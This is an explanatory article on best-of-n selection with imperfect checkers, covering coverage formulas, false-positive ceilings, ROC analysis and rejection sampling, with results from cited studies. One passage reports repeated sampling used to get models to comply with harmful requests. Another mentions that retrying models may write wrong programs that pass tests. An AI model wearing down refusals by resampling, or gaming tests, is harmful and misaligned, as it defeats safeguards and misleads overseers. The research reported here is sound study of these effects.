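# Best-of-n selection with an imperfect checker

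## Sampling many answers and keeping one

A language model draws each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same question asked twice can get one right answer and one wrong one. Best-of-n selection uses this variation by sampling n answers to a question and keeping the one that a checker ranks highest. The generator, the model that produces the answers, does not change. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) calls the method sampling-based search, and other papers call it repeated sampling or resampling.

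An everyday example is a crossword solver who is stuck on a seven-letter clue, asks a chatbot for ten suggestions, and pencils in one that fits the letters already on the grid. The solver can check that a word fits even without being able to think of it. Sometimes two suggestions fit, and the solver may choose the wrong one.

Programmers do the same thing with bugs. They ask a model for many patches, run the project's unit tests on each (small programs that feed the code an input and compare the output with the expected one), and keep a patch that passes. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested this on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports from open-source projects. With one attempt per bug, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of them. With 250 attempts per bug, it produced at least one passing patch for 56%, while the best single-attempt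 system of the time, built on stronger models, fixed 43%. The tests were the benchmark's own grading tests, which a working programmer would not have, so the 56% is the share of bugs for which at least one of the 250 patches was good.

### A right answer, and a checker that finds it

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes the chance of success as the probability that the samples include a correct answer, times the probability that the checker picks it if it is there. More sampling raises the first factor but does not by itself raise the second. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, prove this with an extreme example. All but one of M possible answers are good, and the generator draws uniformly from all M regardless of which one is bad. Good answers are easy to sample, but even a million draws give no information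 about which answer is bad.

The same team measured both factors on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks, with GPT-5.4 nano as the generator. A single attempt solved 67.0% of the tasks, and at least one of eight attempts was correct on 79.0%. An AI selector, which threw out patches it judged faulty and compared the rest in pairs without access to the grading tests, reached 76.4%. It therefore gained 9.4 of the 12 percentage points that perfect selection would have gained. In 89% of the tasks that still failed, none of the eight patches was correct, so a better selector would have solved few of them.

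Sometimes the samples are so alike that selection can gain little. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) reports an experiment with five samples per question on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. In 520 of 594 sets, all five samples gave the same letter, and a perfect selector would have added only three points. One AI selector in the experiment chose the right answer in 5 of the 18 cases where the first sample was wrong and a later one was right. But it switched to a wrong answer in 15 of the 283 cases where the first sample was right, so it did worse than no selection.

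### Coverage

The first factor has a simple formula. Let p be the base success rate, the probability that one sampled answer is correct. One sample fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent samples all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Coverage, also written pass@n, is the probability that at least one of the n is correct:

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each sample is independently correct with probability p = 0.05, ten samples all fail with probability 0.95^10, about 0.60, so coverage, the chance that at least one is correct, is 40%. Twenty samples give 64%, fifty give 92% and a hundred give 99.4%. Each further sample multiplies the chance that all fail by 0.95, so on any one problem that chance shrinks exponentially.

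Coverage over a whole benchmark grows much more slowly, because problems differ in difficulty. If half the problems have p = 0.10 and the other half have p = 0, the average is still 0.05, but ten samples cover 33% of the problems instead of 40%, and no number of samples covers more than half. The same effect appears in real data. Iyengar notes that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, solves problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten samples would cover 96% of them. Using the measured rate for each problem, the coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

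Earlier experiments had found that the average failure rate across a benchmark falls roughly as a power of n, far more slowly than the exponential fall on any single problem. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain the slower fall by the tail of very hard problems. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, for instance, average failure after n samples would be 1/(n + 1), which is 9% after ten samples and still 1% after a hundred. A single problem with the average success rate of 0.5 would fail only 0.1% of the time after ten. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the power law appears exactly when the distribution of success rates itself follows a power law near zero.

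They checked this on MATH problems and on repeated attempts to get models to comply with harmful requests. In both settings, each problem or request followed the exponential curve while the average followed a power law. One model's refusal rate fell faster than any power law, and its data had no hard tail because every request succeeded within the sampling budget.

The tail can also include problems that the generator will never solve. Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 samples per problem and estimated coverage at each smaller n as the chance that a random n of those samples would include a correct one. For Pythia-160M, a tiny model, coverage on MATH rose from 0.27% with one sample to 57% with 10,000. On CodeContests, a set of programming contest problems, coverage stayed at zero for every Pythia model at every sample count.

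### Measuring a checker

The second factor depends on how often the checker is wrong, and in which direction. Take 1,000 answers from a generator with p = 0.05, and a checker that accepts or rejects each:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Wrong answers | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, here 45 of 50, or 90%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, 45 of 140, or 32%. So 68% of accepted answers are wrong (one minus precision), although the checker rejects 90% of wrong answers. The 68% is the 95 wrongly accepted answers divided by all 140 accepted answers, while the FPR is the same 95 divided by all 950 wrong answers.

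Precision depends on the generator as well as the checker. Given 1,000 answers of which 800 are correct, the same checker accepts 720 correct ones and 20 wrong ones. Its FPR is still 10%, but now less than 3% of the accepted answers are wrong. The likelihood ratio, TPR divided by FPR, is 9 for both generators, as long as the two error rates hold steady. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by this ratio, so in the table they rise from 50:950 to 45:95. Precision is also the upper limit on the success rate of accept-or-reject selection, which approaches it as n grows.

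Some papers use "false positive rate" for both quantities, and confusing them can reverse a finding. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports that weaker models have more false positives on coding tests, meaning a larger share of their passing programs is wrong. Iyengar reports that on one of the same benchmarks stronger models have the higher false positive rate, meaning a larger share of their wrong programs passes, and both findings can be true of the same programs.

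Many checkers produce a score and accept an answer if its score is above a chosen threshold. Suppose a stricter threshold for the checker in the table lets through only 30 correct answers and 10 wrong ones. TPR drops to 60%, FPR drops to about 1%, and precision rises to 75%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves from strictest to loosest. It runs from (0, 0), where the checker rejects everything, to (1, 1), where it accepts everything. A checker that guesses at random has a curve along the diagonal between these points, and a good checker's curve lies far above it. A theorem in *ROC-n-reroll* gives the exact relationship between the shape of this curve and the accuracy of best-of-n selection on a question.

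The usual single-number summary is the area under the ROC curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It measures discrimination, which is how well the checker separates right answers from wrong ones across all thresholds. Two checkers with the same area can still differ a good deal at strict thresholds, which are the ones that apply when selecting from many answers.

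### Filtering, ranking and voting

Different papers use "best-of-n" to mean filtering, ranking or voting, and these methods fail in different ways. Filtering checks each answer separately against a standard, as in the table, and returns one that passes. If none passes, it returns nothing.

Ranking keeps the answer with the top score, so it always returns an answer, even when all the candidates are poor. It also needs scores fine enough to separate the best candidates. Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested this on GSM-Plus, a set of school-level arithmetic problems. When an AI critic scored each answer by itself, ties for first place rose from 56% to 93% of cases as the pool grew from two answers to eight, and the critic captured a shrinking share of the available gain. Comparing answers in pairs continued to capture 77% to 80% of that gain.

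Majority voting needs no separate checker. It returns the most common final answer, so the answers must be short enough to match exactly, such as a number or an option letter. It can't be used for essays or programs, because hardly any two samples are the same. Voting also works only when the right answer is the most common one. If the correct number turns up in 10% of samples and one particular wrong number in 30%, a vote among ten samples will sometimes be right by luck, but a vote among 10,000 almost never will, even though about a thousand of those samples are correct. On the harder MATH problems, the pairwise selector of Sunkaraneni and colleagues reached 71.2% and clearly beat majority voting. A single sample scored 48.8%, and coverage was 75.0%.

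### Checkers that never accept a wrong answer, and the rest

A few checkers have an FPR of zero. The standard case is a proof checker such as Lean, a program that goes through a formal mathematical proof step by step and accepts it only if every step follows. Precision is then 100% for any generator, and success can rise with coverage for as long as coverage rises. Stroebl and colleagues point out that false rejections matter much less here, since the remedy is to draw more samples until the checker accepts a correct proof. (The guarantee covers the formal statement; whether that statement captures the question someone had in mind is a separate matter.)

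Most tasks have no perfect checker. Unit tests cover a limited set of inputs, so a program can pass them all and still fail on another input. They can also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues ran published correct solutions to 122 CodeContests problems through the benchmark's own tests, and for 35 of the problems, some of those solutions failed.

AI judges are language models asked whether an answer is right. They can assess almost any kind of text, but they accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones. Zhao and colleagues found that the leading models of the time were remarkably weak at checking answers by default, and did better when they could compare several answers side by side. A person who reads ten answers and picks the most convincing one is also a checker, with a TPR and an FPR.

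### The gap on MATH

Ordinary math problems, with answers in words and numbers, have neither a proof checker nor a test suite. In 2024 Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 answers to each of 128 MATH problems from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, was 82.9% at 100 samples and 98.44% at 10,000. They then tried three ways of selecting an answer from the same samples: majority voting, the top score from a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and a vote weighted by those scores. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the largest improvement in accuracy among the three was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

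At least some of the correct answers came from sound reasoning that a checker could have recognised. On GSM8K, an easier set of school problems, the team read 105 of the model's solutions that ended in the right answer and judged the reasoning sound in 96 of them.

Iyengar retraced the voting curve on the released MATH samples. Voting accuracy levels off near 43%, while coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, reaches 98%. A perfect checker choosing from the same answers would have scored 55 points higher than the vote.

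## Why wrong acceptances cap success

With an accept-or-reject checker, the success rate levels off below coverage, as it did with majority voting on MATH, and a short calculation gives the exact level. Suppose a system filters n answers and returns one of the accepted ones at random, failing if the checker rejects them all. For a given n, Iyengar's formula for the success rate of this rule needs only p, TPR and FPR.

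### The success formula

Take a single answer. It is correct with probability p, and the checker accepts a correct answer with probability TPR, so the chance that it is both correct and accepted is

a = TPR × p

A wrong answer gets through with probability FPR × (1 − p). Adding the two gives the chance that the checker accepts the answer at all:

s = a + FPR × (1 − p)

For the checker from the table of 1,000 answers, with p = 0.05, TPR = 0.9 and FPR = 0.1, a is 0.045 and s is 0.045 + 0.095 = 0.14. The checker accepts about one answer in seven, and 32% of the accepted answers (a/s) are correct.

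Now draw answers one at a time and stop at the first acceptance. To stop at the k-th answer with a correct one, the checker must reject the k − 1 answers before it, which has probability (1 − s)^(k−1), and the k-th must be both correct and accepted, which has probability a. Summing (1 − s)^(k−1) × a from k = 1 to n is a geometric series, and the total is

success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n)

The term in brackets is the chance that the checker accepts at least one of the n answers, and a/s is the precision. As n grows, the bracketed term approaches 1, so success approaches a ceiling of a/s. In the example, success is 25% with ten samples (0.321 × 0.779), 31% with twenty, and 32% with a hundred, even though coverage with a hundred samples is 99.4%.

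The sum describes stopping at the first acceptance, while the original rule drew all n answers and picked a random accepted one. Iyengar's proof shows that the two rules succeed equally often. Picking a random accepted answer is the same as shuffling all n answers and taking the first accepted one. Since the answers are independent draws from one generator, shuffling them doesn't change how often the first accepted one is correct.

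Stopping early therefore saves samples without lowering the success rate. With s = 0.14, the first acceptance comes after about seven draws on average, so a system with a budget of 100 samples would rarely use most of it. Iyengar simulated this on CodeContests problems with the public tests as the checker. Stopping at the first acceptance matched the success rate of using the whole budget and cost 5% to 25% less. Moving the savings to problems that had no accepted answer yet raised the success rate by 0.56 percentage points on average. The gain was small because no model in the experiment ever solved most of the problems.

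### The ceiling in odds

Dividing a, the chance of a correct acceptance, by FPR × (1 − p), the chance of a wrong one, gives the odds that an accepted answer is correct:

odds after acceptance = p/(1 − p) × TPR/FPR

This is the multiplication by the likelihood ratio from the table of 1,000 answers, and it does not depend on n. Drawing more samples raises the chance that the checker accepts something, but not the chance that an accepted answer is correct.

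Stroebl and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that if a strong model's single answer is right more often than a weak model's accepted answer, the weak model can't catch up however many samples it draws. In this example, a model that gets 35% right on one unchecked try beats the 5% generator even when the generator has this checker and unlimited samples.

The odds form also gives the quality of checker that a target requires. A 90% success rate means odds of 9 to 1. A generator with p = 0.05 starts at odds of 1 to 19, so the likelihood ratio has to be at least 9 × 19 = 171. A checker that accepts 90% of correct answers would then have to let through no more than one wrong answer in 190. Other starting points and targets need the following ratios:

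| Base success rate | Ceiling of 50% | Ceiling of 90% | Ceiling of 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 891 | 9,801 |
| 5% | 19 | 171 | 1,881 |
| 20% | 4 | 36 | 396 |
| 50% | 1 | 9 | 99 |

Most of the room for improvement is in the FPR. Raising the example checker's TPR from 90% to 100% lifts the likelihood ratio from 9 to 10 and the ceiling from 32% to 34%. Halving its FPR instead lifts the ceiling to 49%.

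Checkers built from language models often have likelihood ratios far below 171. In Iyengar's data on 500 MATH problems, one call to a randomly chosen AI judge accepted 93% of correct answers and 51% of wrong ones, a ratio of 1.8. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) analyzed stored reward-model scores on problems that Llama-3.1-8B solves less than 30% of the time. The best reward model on MATH, a Qwen-family model that scores each reasoning step, accepted 15% of correct answers at a threshold that let through 1% of wrong ones, a ratio of 15. On GPQA, another reward model accepted 3% of correct answers when its threshold let through 1% of wrong ones, a ratio of about 3.

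### Small budgets and strict thresholds

At small n, a checker that accepts some wrong answers performs almost as well as one that accepts the same correct answers and no wrong ones. Given the same samples, the two lead to the same result unless the flawed checker accepts at least one wrong answer. That happens with probability at most n × FPR × (1 − p), so the flawed checker's success rate is lower by at most this much. With an FPR of 0.1% and ten samples, the difference is at most one percentage point.

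The bound is generous, and the actual loss is usually smaller. These are the success rates for p = 0.05 and TPR = 0.9:

| Samples | Success if FPR = 0 | Success if FPR = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| 5 | 20.6% | 17.0% |
| 10 | 36.9% | 25.0% |
| 20 | 60.2% | 30.6% |
| 50 | 90.0% | 32.1% |

The 10% error rate lowers success by less than half a point with two samples and by 58 points with fifty. As a rule of thumb, when n × FPR is well below 1, the checker works about as well as a perfect one, and when it is well above 1, the system is at its ceiling. A checker that looks good enough in an experiment with four or eight samples may therefore not be good enough for a run with a thousand.

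By the same arithmetic, the best threshold depends on the number of samples. Bae's step-by-step reward model accepted 15% of correct answers at a threshold that let through 1% of wrong ones, and 54% at a looser threshold that let through 5%. The generator's average success rate on those problems was 13%. If every problem were equally hard, the strict threshold would have the higher ceiling, 69% against 62%. But it accepts answers so rarely that the success rate with ten samples would be only 17%, against 43% for the loose threshold. By a hundred samples, the strict threshold would be ahead, at 65%.

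### Rejecting right answers

A checker can also lower success by rejecting correct answers, especially when there are few other samples to fall back on. With one sample, the formula reduces to success = a = TPR × p, so a checker that can only reject answers cannot raise success above p.

Iyengar measured this on 492 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, using a 32-billion-parameter coding agent and an AI checker that estimated the probability that each patch was right. Submitting the agent's single patch unchecked fixed 32.5% of the bugs. Submitting it only when the checker gave it at least a 50% chance of being right fixed 25.1%, because the checker rejected nearly a quarter of the correct patches and there was no second attempt to replace them.

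If the system submits a rejected patch when it has nothing better, the single-attempt success rate goes back to 32.5%. Holding the patch back may be worth the 7-point drop in success rate if a wrong patch does more damage than no patch, but this scoring treats the two as equal failures.

If all bugs were equally hard, filtering two patches would beat submitting one unchecked whenever TPR × (2 − s) is greater than 1, where TPR is the share of correct patches the checker accepts and s is the share of all patches it accepts. This checker accepted 77% of correct patches, so the condition holds unless it accepts more than about 70% of all patches. On the real data, Iyengar's planning method, which picks a threshold from a small labelled trial, produced a similar schedule, with no checker for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one from four upwards.

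At larger budgets, false rejections matter much less than false acceptances. Bae divided a shared budget, averaging 16 attempts per problem, among math and programming problems that the generators mostly failed. A problem left the pool as soon as the checker accepted an answer. For two small Pythia models, using a related model's past results to choose the next problem solved 11 to 12 percentage points more MATH problems than trying the problems in turn. When the checker wrongly rejected 20% of correct answers, that gain stayed about the same, at 12 points for both models. When it wrongly accepted 5% of wrong answers, the gain fell to 0.6 points for one model and 0.3 for the other.

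The odds form shows where the asymmetry comes from. Losing a fifth of the correct answers multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.8, while raising the FPR from zero to 5% lowers it from infinity to 20. If the generator never solves a problem, sixteen attempts at a 5% FPR give a 56% chance that the checker accepts at least one wrong answer, which removes the problem from the pool as if it were solved.

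### Flipping a perfect grader's verdicts

The formula can be tested directly by adding a known amount of error to a checker that makes no mistakes, as Hou (2026) did in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*. A one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model wrote 32 answers to each of 512 school math problems from GSM8K, and 20.9% of the answers were correct. The grader compared each final answer with the reference solution. Hou then flipped a random share of the grader's verdicts. Flipping 10% of them gave a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%.

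When the grader made no errors, best-of-32 scored 77.2%, exactly the coverage. Its score fell to 53.1% when the grader was wrong 10% of the time, 28.7% at 30%, and 21.1% at 50%, which is about what a random answer would score. Majority voting on the same answers, without a grader, scored 45.5%, which was better than best-of-32 with a grader that was wrong 30% of the time.

If every question had the same success rate of 20.9%, the formula would give 70% at 10% flips and 38% at 30%. Both are well above the measurements, so either Hou used a different rule from the formula's or the success rate varies between questions.

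The selection rule matters little. Hou describes it as keeping the highest-scored answer, but the verdicts are only yes or no, so most of the 32 answers tie. Hou does not state how the experiment broke ties or what it did when the grader rejected every answer. Any tie-break that ignores the content of the answers has the same expected success as the random pick the formula assumes. Total rejection is rare and has almost no effect on success. At 10% flips, a question with 32 wrong answers has a 3% chance of 32 rejections, and anything the system then returned would be wrong anyway. Across all levels of difficulty, returning a rejected answer instead of nothing changes the 10% result by less than 0.01 percentage points.

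The 32 samples included a correct answer for only 77% of questions, because some questions are much harder than others. If every sample had a 20.9% chance of being correct on every question, the figure would be 99.9%. On the 23% of questions with no correct sample, even a perfect grader has no right answer to pick, and a flawed one will almost certainly accept a wrong answer. Some other questions have only one or two correct answers among the 32, and a flawed grader accepts more wrong answers than that.

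A simple calculation shows how much of the gap this accounts for. Assume that the success rates of individual questions follow a beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter family of curves between 0 and 1, and choose its parameters to match Hou's average of 20.9% and coverage of 77.2%. (They come out near 0.48 and 1.83.) Applying the formula question by question and averaging gives the last column:

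| Verdicts flipped | Measured | Formula, equal difficulty | Formula, varied difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 99.9% | 77.2% (fitted) |
| 10% | 53.1% | 70% | 52% |
| 30% | 28.7% | 38% | 32% |
| 50% | 21.1% | 21% | 21% |

The calculation uses none of the results with flipped verdicts, yet it is within 2 points of the measurement at 10% flips and within about 3 points at 30%. With 512 questions, a chance error of 2 points in either direction is normal. Varied difficulty therefore seems to explain nearly all of the gap.

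Hou explains the loss differently: selection takes the extreme of a noisy ranking, and it becomes more sensitive to noise as n grows. This explanation needs correcting for yes-or-no verdicts. On any single question, when verdicts are sometimes flipped, success rises with n towards the precision and never falls. The gap between success and coverage grows because coverage keeps rising after success levels off near the precision.

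The experiment also used a checker that tested only whether a response had the required answer tags. Best-of-32 with that checker scored 21.3%, again no better than chance. On GSM8K's test questions, the checker accepted all of the model's correct answers, a TPR of 100%, but also 93% of its wrong ones. The likelihood ratio was 1.08, so passing the check was almost no evidence that an answer was correct.

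The noise did far less damage when Hou used the same flipped grader to train the model instead of to choose its answers. With 10% of grades flipped, selection kept 57% of its possible gain, while two training runs kept 91% and 106% of the improvement that the exact grader produced. The training percentages are rough because the exact grader had only one run. Training averages over thousands of graded answers, so random errors mostly cancel, whereas selection depends on one accepted answer.

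### What a late acceptance means

When p is known, the odds formula does not depend on n. In practice p is unknown, and a run of rejections is evidence that the question is hard, so p is probably low. An answer accepted after nine rejections therefore deserves less trust than one accepted on the first try.

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) give a formula for the chance that an accepted answer is wrong, which does not depend on n when p is known. They then consider an unknown p, with all values equally likely beforehand, and a checker that rejects every answer except the last of N. They prove that the expected chance that the accepted answer is wrong rises strictly with N in this case, because each extra rejection lowers the estimate of p.

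In the same study, human experts re-judged accepted solutions to math problems. They rejected 28% of the solutions when a problem had needed two attempts to yield an accepted one, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Two AI judges rejected fewer, 24% and 13% in the hardest group, but their rejection rates also roughly doubled from the easiest group to the hardest.

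How quickly trust in an accepted program should fall with each earlier rejection depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. Stroebl and colleagues modelled HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, as two groups of tasks, using rates measured for Llama 3.1 8B. The model gets 87% of its attempts right on the easy 58% of tasks and 13% on the hard 42%. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. One rejection cuts the chance that a task is easy from 58% to 17%, and a second cuts it to 3%. An accepted program is correct 84% of the time if it came on the first attempt, 58% on the second and 42% on the third.

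Mixed difficulty also lowers the ceiling. Putting the average success rate of 56% into the formula gives a ceiling of 84%, but computing the ceiling for each group and averaging gives 72%. The same thing happens whenever a checker is better than chance and equally accurate on all tasks. Precision rises steeply with p on hard tasks and flattens on easy ones, so higher success on easy tasks can't make up for lower success on hard ones.

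### Independent samples and fixed error rates

The formula assumes that the answers to a question are independent and that TPR and FPR are constant for that question, but the rates can differ between questions. Using one pair of rates for a whole benchmark can make the estimated success rate much too low or much too high.

Suppose the 10% FPR in the running example is an average, and the checker accepts every wrong answer on one question in ten and none on the other nine. Then the ceiling is about 5% on the first question and 100% on the other nine, so the average ceiling is 90%. The same 10% spread evenly over all questions caps success at 32%. Real test suites lie between these cases. Iyengar found that the public tests in CodeContests accepted no wrong programs on most problems and a large share of them on a few. Where many questions have an FPR near zero, average success can rise slowly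 towards its ceiling over thousands of samples, so a curve that is still rising does not prove that the checker is sound.

Error rates can also vary with difficulty. The AI checker in the SWE-bench experiment was more lenient on easy bugs. Forecasts of its performance were off by 5.4 points on average when they used one pair of error rates for all bugs, and by 2.7 when they let the rates vary by bug. Using a single pair also led the planner to choose too strict a threshold at 16 attempts.

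Repeated answers make the FPR harder to measure. If a generator gives the same wrong answer in 60% of its samples and the checker always accepts it, the formula still holds, with a very high FPR for that question. But a trial with a hundred samples and only four distinct wrong answers in effect tests the checker on only four wrong answers, so the estimated FPR may be far off. Iyengar names duplicates and near-duplicates as a possible source of error in his forecasts, especially at large n.

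Attempts are not independent when a system retries with feedback from a failed run, so Bae excludes such systems. A model that reads the failing test and revises its program has a different p on each attempt, and it may also write wrong programs that are better at passing the tests, so a and s both change from one attempt to the next.

If half the samples come from a strong model and half from a weak one, the rest of the argument still holds, but stopping at the first acceptance is no longer the same as picking at random among the accepted answers, because the result depends on which model goes first. With the example checker, an accepted answer is right 90% of the time if its generator has p = 0.5 and 32% of the time if its generator has p = 0.05, so the strong model should go first.

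## Picking the highest-scored answer

An accept-or-reject checker doesn't rank the answers it accepts, so the system has to choose one of them at random. Reward models and many AI judges give scores, so a system can keep the highest-scored answer without using a threshold.

Picking the highest-scored answer becomes a stricter selection as n grows. The higher of two scores may be quite ordinary, but the highest of 10,000 comes from the extreme top of the score range. Accuracy at large n therefore depends on how often the answers with the very highest scores are right. A checker that is good overall can be bad in that range, and one that is bad overall can be good there.

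*ROC-n-reroll* (ICLR 2026) derives the exact accuracy of best-of-n on a single question. For a given n, accuracy depends only on the base success rate p and the checker's ROC curve for answers to that question. Two checkers with the same curve therefore give the same accuracy at every n, however they compute their scores.

### Two answers

With two answers, there are three cases. Both are right with probability p², and then any choice is right. Both are wrong with probability (1 − p)², and then no choice helps. With probability 2p(1 − p) there is one of each, and the right one scores higher with a probability equal to the area under the ROC curve, since that is what the area measures. Adding up gives

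accuracy with two answers = p² + 2p(1 − p) × area

With p = 0.3 and an area of 0.76, both answers are right 9% of the time. Exactly one is right 42% of the time, and the checker ranks it first in 76% of those cases, which adds 32%. Accuracy therefore rises from 30% to 41%. A perfect checker would raise it to 51%, and random scoring would leave it at 30%.

For two answers, the area is all that matters about the checker. From three answers upwards, the shape of the curve matters too.

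### Any number of answers

Let the ROC curve T(F) be the TPR at the threshold whose FPR is F. The formula for n answers comes from the probability that a wrong answer gets the highest score.

Pick a wrong answer, and let F be the share of all wrong answers that score higher than it does. Because the pick is random, F is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A rival answer is wrong with probability 1 − p, and then it scores lower with probability 1 − F. It is right with probability p, and then it scores lower with probability 1 − T(F). So the chance that a rival scores lower is

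ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F))

The wrong answer wins if all n − 1 rivals score lower, which has probability ψ(F)^(n−1). Averaging this over F, then multiplying by 1 − p (the chance that a given answer is wrong) and by n (any of the answers could be the winner), gives the chance of a wrong winner. Therefore

accuracy = 1 − n(1 − p) × ∫ ψ(F)^(n−1) dF, with F running from 0 to 1

For a perfect checker T(F) is 1 everywhere, and the formula reduces to coverage, 1 − (1 − p)^n.

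### The ceiling

For large n, ψ(F)^(n−1) is almost zero except where F is close to 0, which is the region of the strictest thresholds. Suppose the ROC curve starts at the origin with slope T′(0). Close to the origin it is nearly a straight line, and the integral has a simple value. As n grows, accuracy approaches

ceiling = T′(0)p / (T′(0)p + 1 − p)

As n grows, accuracy approaches a ceiling that depends only on the generator's success rate and on how the checker scores the answers it ranks highest. If some right answers outscore every wrong one, the curve starts above zero and the ceiling is 100%.

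The slope T′(0) is the likelihood ratio, TPR divided by FPR, at an extremely strict threshold. The odds of success at the ceiling are p/(1 − p) × T′(0), the same rule as for accept-or-reject checkers but with the ratio taken at the top of the scale. If the ROC curve is steepest at the origin, picking the top score has a ceiling at least as high as that of any threshold. In Iyengar's data on SWE-bench Verified, keeping the patch with the highest checker score beat every acceptance threshold he tried when there were two or more attempts.

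Two simple cases show how far apart ceilings can be. The figures for both are calculations from the formula, not measurements.

In the first case, the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves (normal distributions) of equal width, and right answers score higher on average. The likelihood ratio grows without limit as the score rises, so the slope at the origin is infinite and the ceiling is 100%. If right answers score one standard deviation higher, the area is 0.76, as in the example with two answers. Accuracy then approaches the ceiling slowly. Starting from p = 0.3, it is 65% with ten samples, 84% with a hundred and 96% with ten thousand.

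In the second case, a share e of wrong answers looks exactly like right answers to the checker, and all other wrong answers score lower. The ROC curve climbs in a straight line from the origin to a TPR of 100% at an FPR of e, so its slope is 1/e and the ceiling is

p / (p + e(1 − p))

For p = 0.05 and e = 0.1 this is 34%. An accept-or-reject checker that accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones has the same ceiling, because in this case the scores cannot separate the top answers any further.

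The second kind of checker can also have an area of 0.76, if e is 0.48. Here are both kinds, with p = 0.3:

| Samples | Perfect checker | Bell curves, area 0.76 | Convincing wrong answers, area 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 41% | 41% |
| 10 | 97% | 65% | 47% |
| 100 | 100% | 84% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 96% | 47% |

Real checkers probably fall between these two cases. The bell-curve case assumes that scores have no upper limit, but a judge that uses a scale from 0 to 10 can't score above 10.

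### When more samples lower accuracy

*ROC-n-reroll* proves that accuracy never falls as n grows if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right. Equivalently, a higher-scored answer is always at least as likely to be right as a lower-scored one.

For example, a checker might separate right from wrong answers perfectly, except for 2% of wrong answers that it scores above everything else. Its area is 0.98. With p = 0.3, each sample has a 1.4% chance of being one of these wrong answers, and the checker picks one whenever any are present. Again using the formula, accuracy rises to 85% with nine samples, then falls to 24% with a hundred and towards zero after that. At a hundred samples, the bell-curve checker is 60 percentage points more accurate, although its area is only 0.76.

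The same problem occurs when scores follow bell curves, if wrong answers vary more in score than right ones. Right answers may score higher on average, but the highest scores come almost entirely from wrong answers, so accuracy approaches zero as n grows.

These results are for answers that are simply right or wrong. Graded quality, as with reward models, needs a different analysis.

### Drawing until an answer scores high enough

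A system with a scoring checker can also set a threshold and stop at the first accepted answer, as in the accept-or-reject case. Without a limit on n, this is rejection sampling. It takes 1/s draws on average, where s is the share of answers the checker accepts, and its accuracy is the checker's precision at that threshold.

For a concave ROC curve, *ROC-n-reroll* proves that rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-n when its average number of draws equals n. With a perfect checker and p = 0.3, a system that accepts every right answer and 29% of wrong ones at random needs two draws on average and is right 60% of the time. Best-of-2 is right 51% of the time. For the bell-curve checker, the formulas give these accuracies:

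| Average draws | Best-of-n | Rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41% | 46% |
| 10 | 65% | 70% |
| 100 | 84% | 87% |

Rejection sampling has an advantage partly because it can vary how many answers it draws. Best-of-n draws all n answers even if the first is excellent, and it returns the best of a bad batch if none is good. Rejection sampling stops early in the first case and continues in the second. The proof compares the thresholds that an answer's score must clear to be selected. In best-of-n, the threshold is the highest score among the other answers, which varies randomly from batch to batch. In rejection sampling, it is fixed at the level that one answer in n reaches. When the ROC curve is concave, best-of-n loses more accuracy in batches with a low threshold than it gains in batches with a high one.

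The advantage eventually disappears because both methods have the same ceiling. They reach it quickly when many wrong answers pass the checker. With p = 0.3 and e = 0.48, rejection sampling reaches 47% after an average of 1.6 draws, and a stricter threshold cannot improve on that.

Rejection sampling is less convenient. The user controls the amount of compute only indirectly, through the threshold, and drawing one answer at a time makes it hard to run the samples in parallel. A threshold that suits an easy question may also be too high for any answer to a hard question.

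Picking the highest-scored answer can also push the output far from what the generator normally writes. Stopping at the first accepted answer multiplies the probability of every acceptable answer by 1/s, where s is the probability that the checker accepts a drawn answer. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, analyze selection under a limit on this kind of shift, and prove that the plain stopping rule breaks the limit whenever it is below 1/s. Their replacement rule sometimes keeps an answer that the checker rejected. They find that rejection-type methods suit tight limits and best-of-n suits loose ones. Some of the methods they compare draw a fixed number of answers, so those methods cannot save samples by stopping early.

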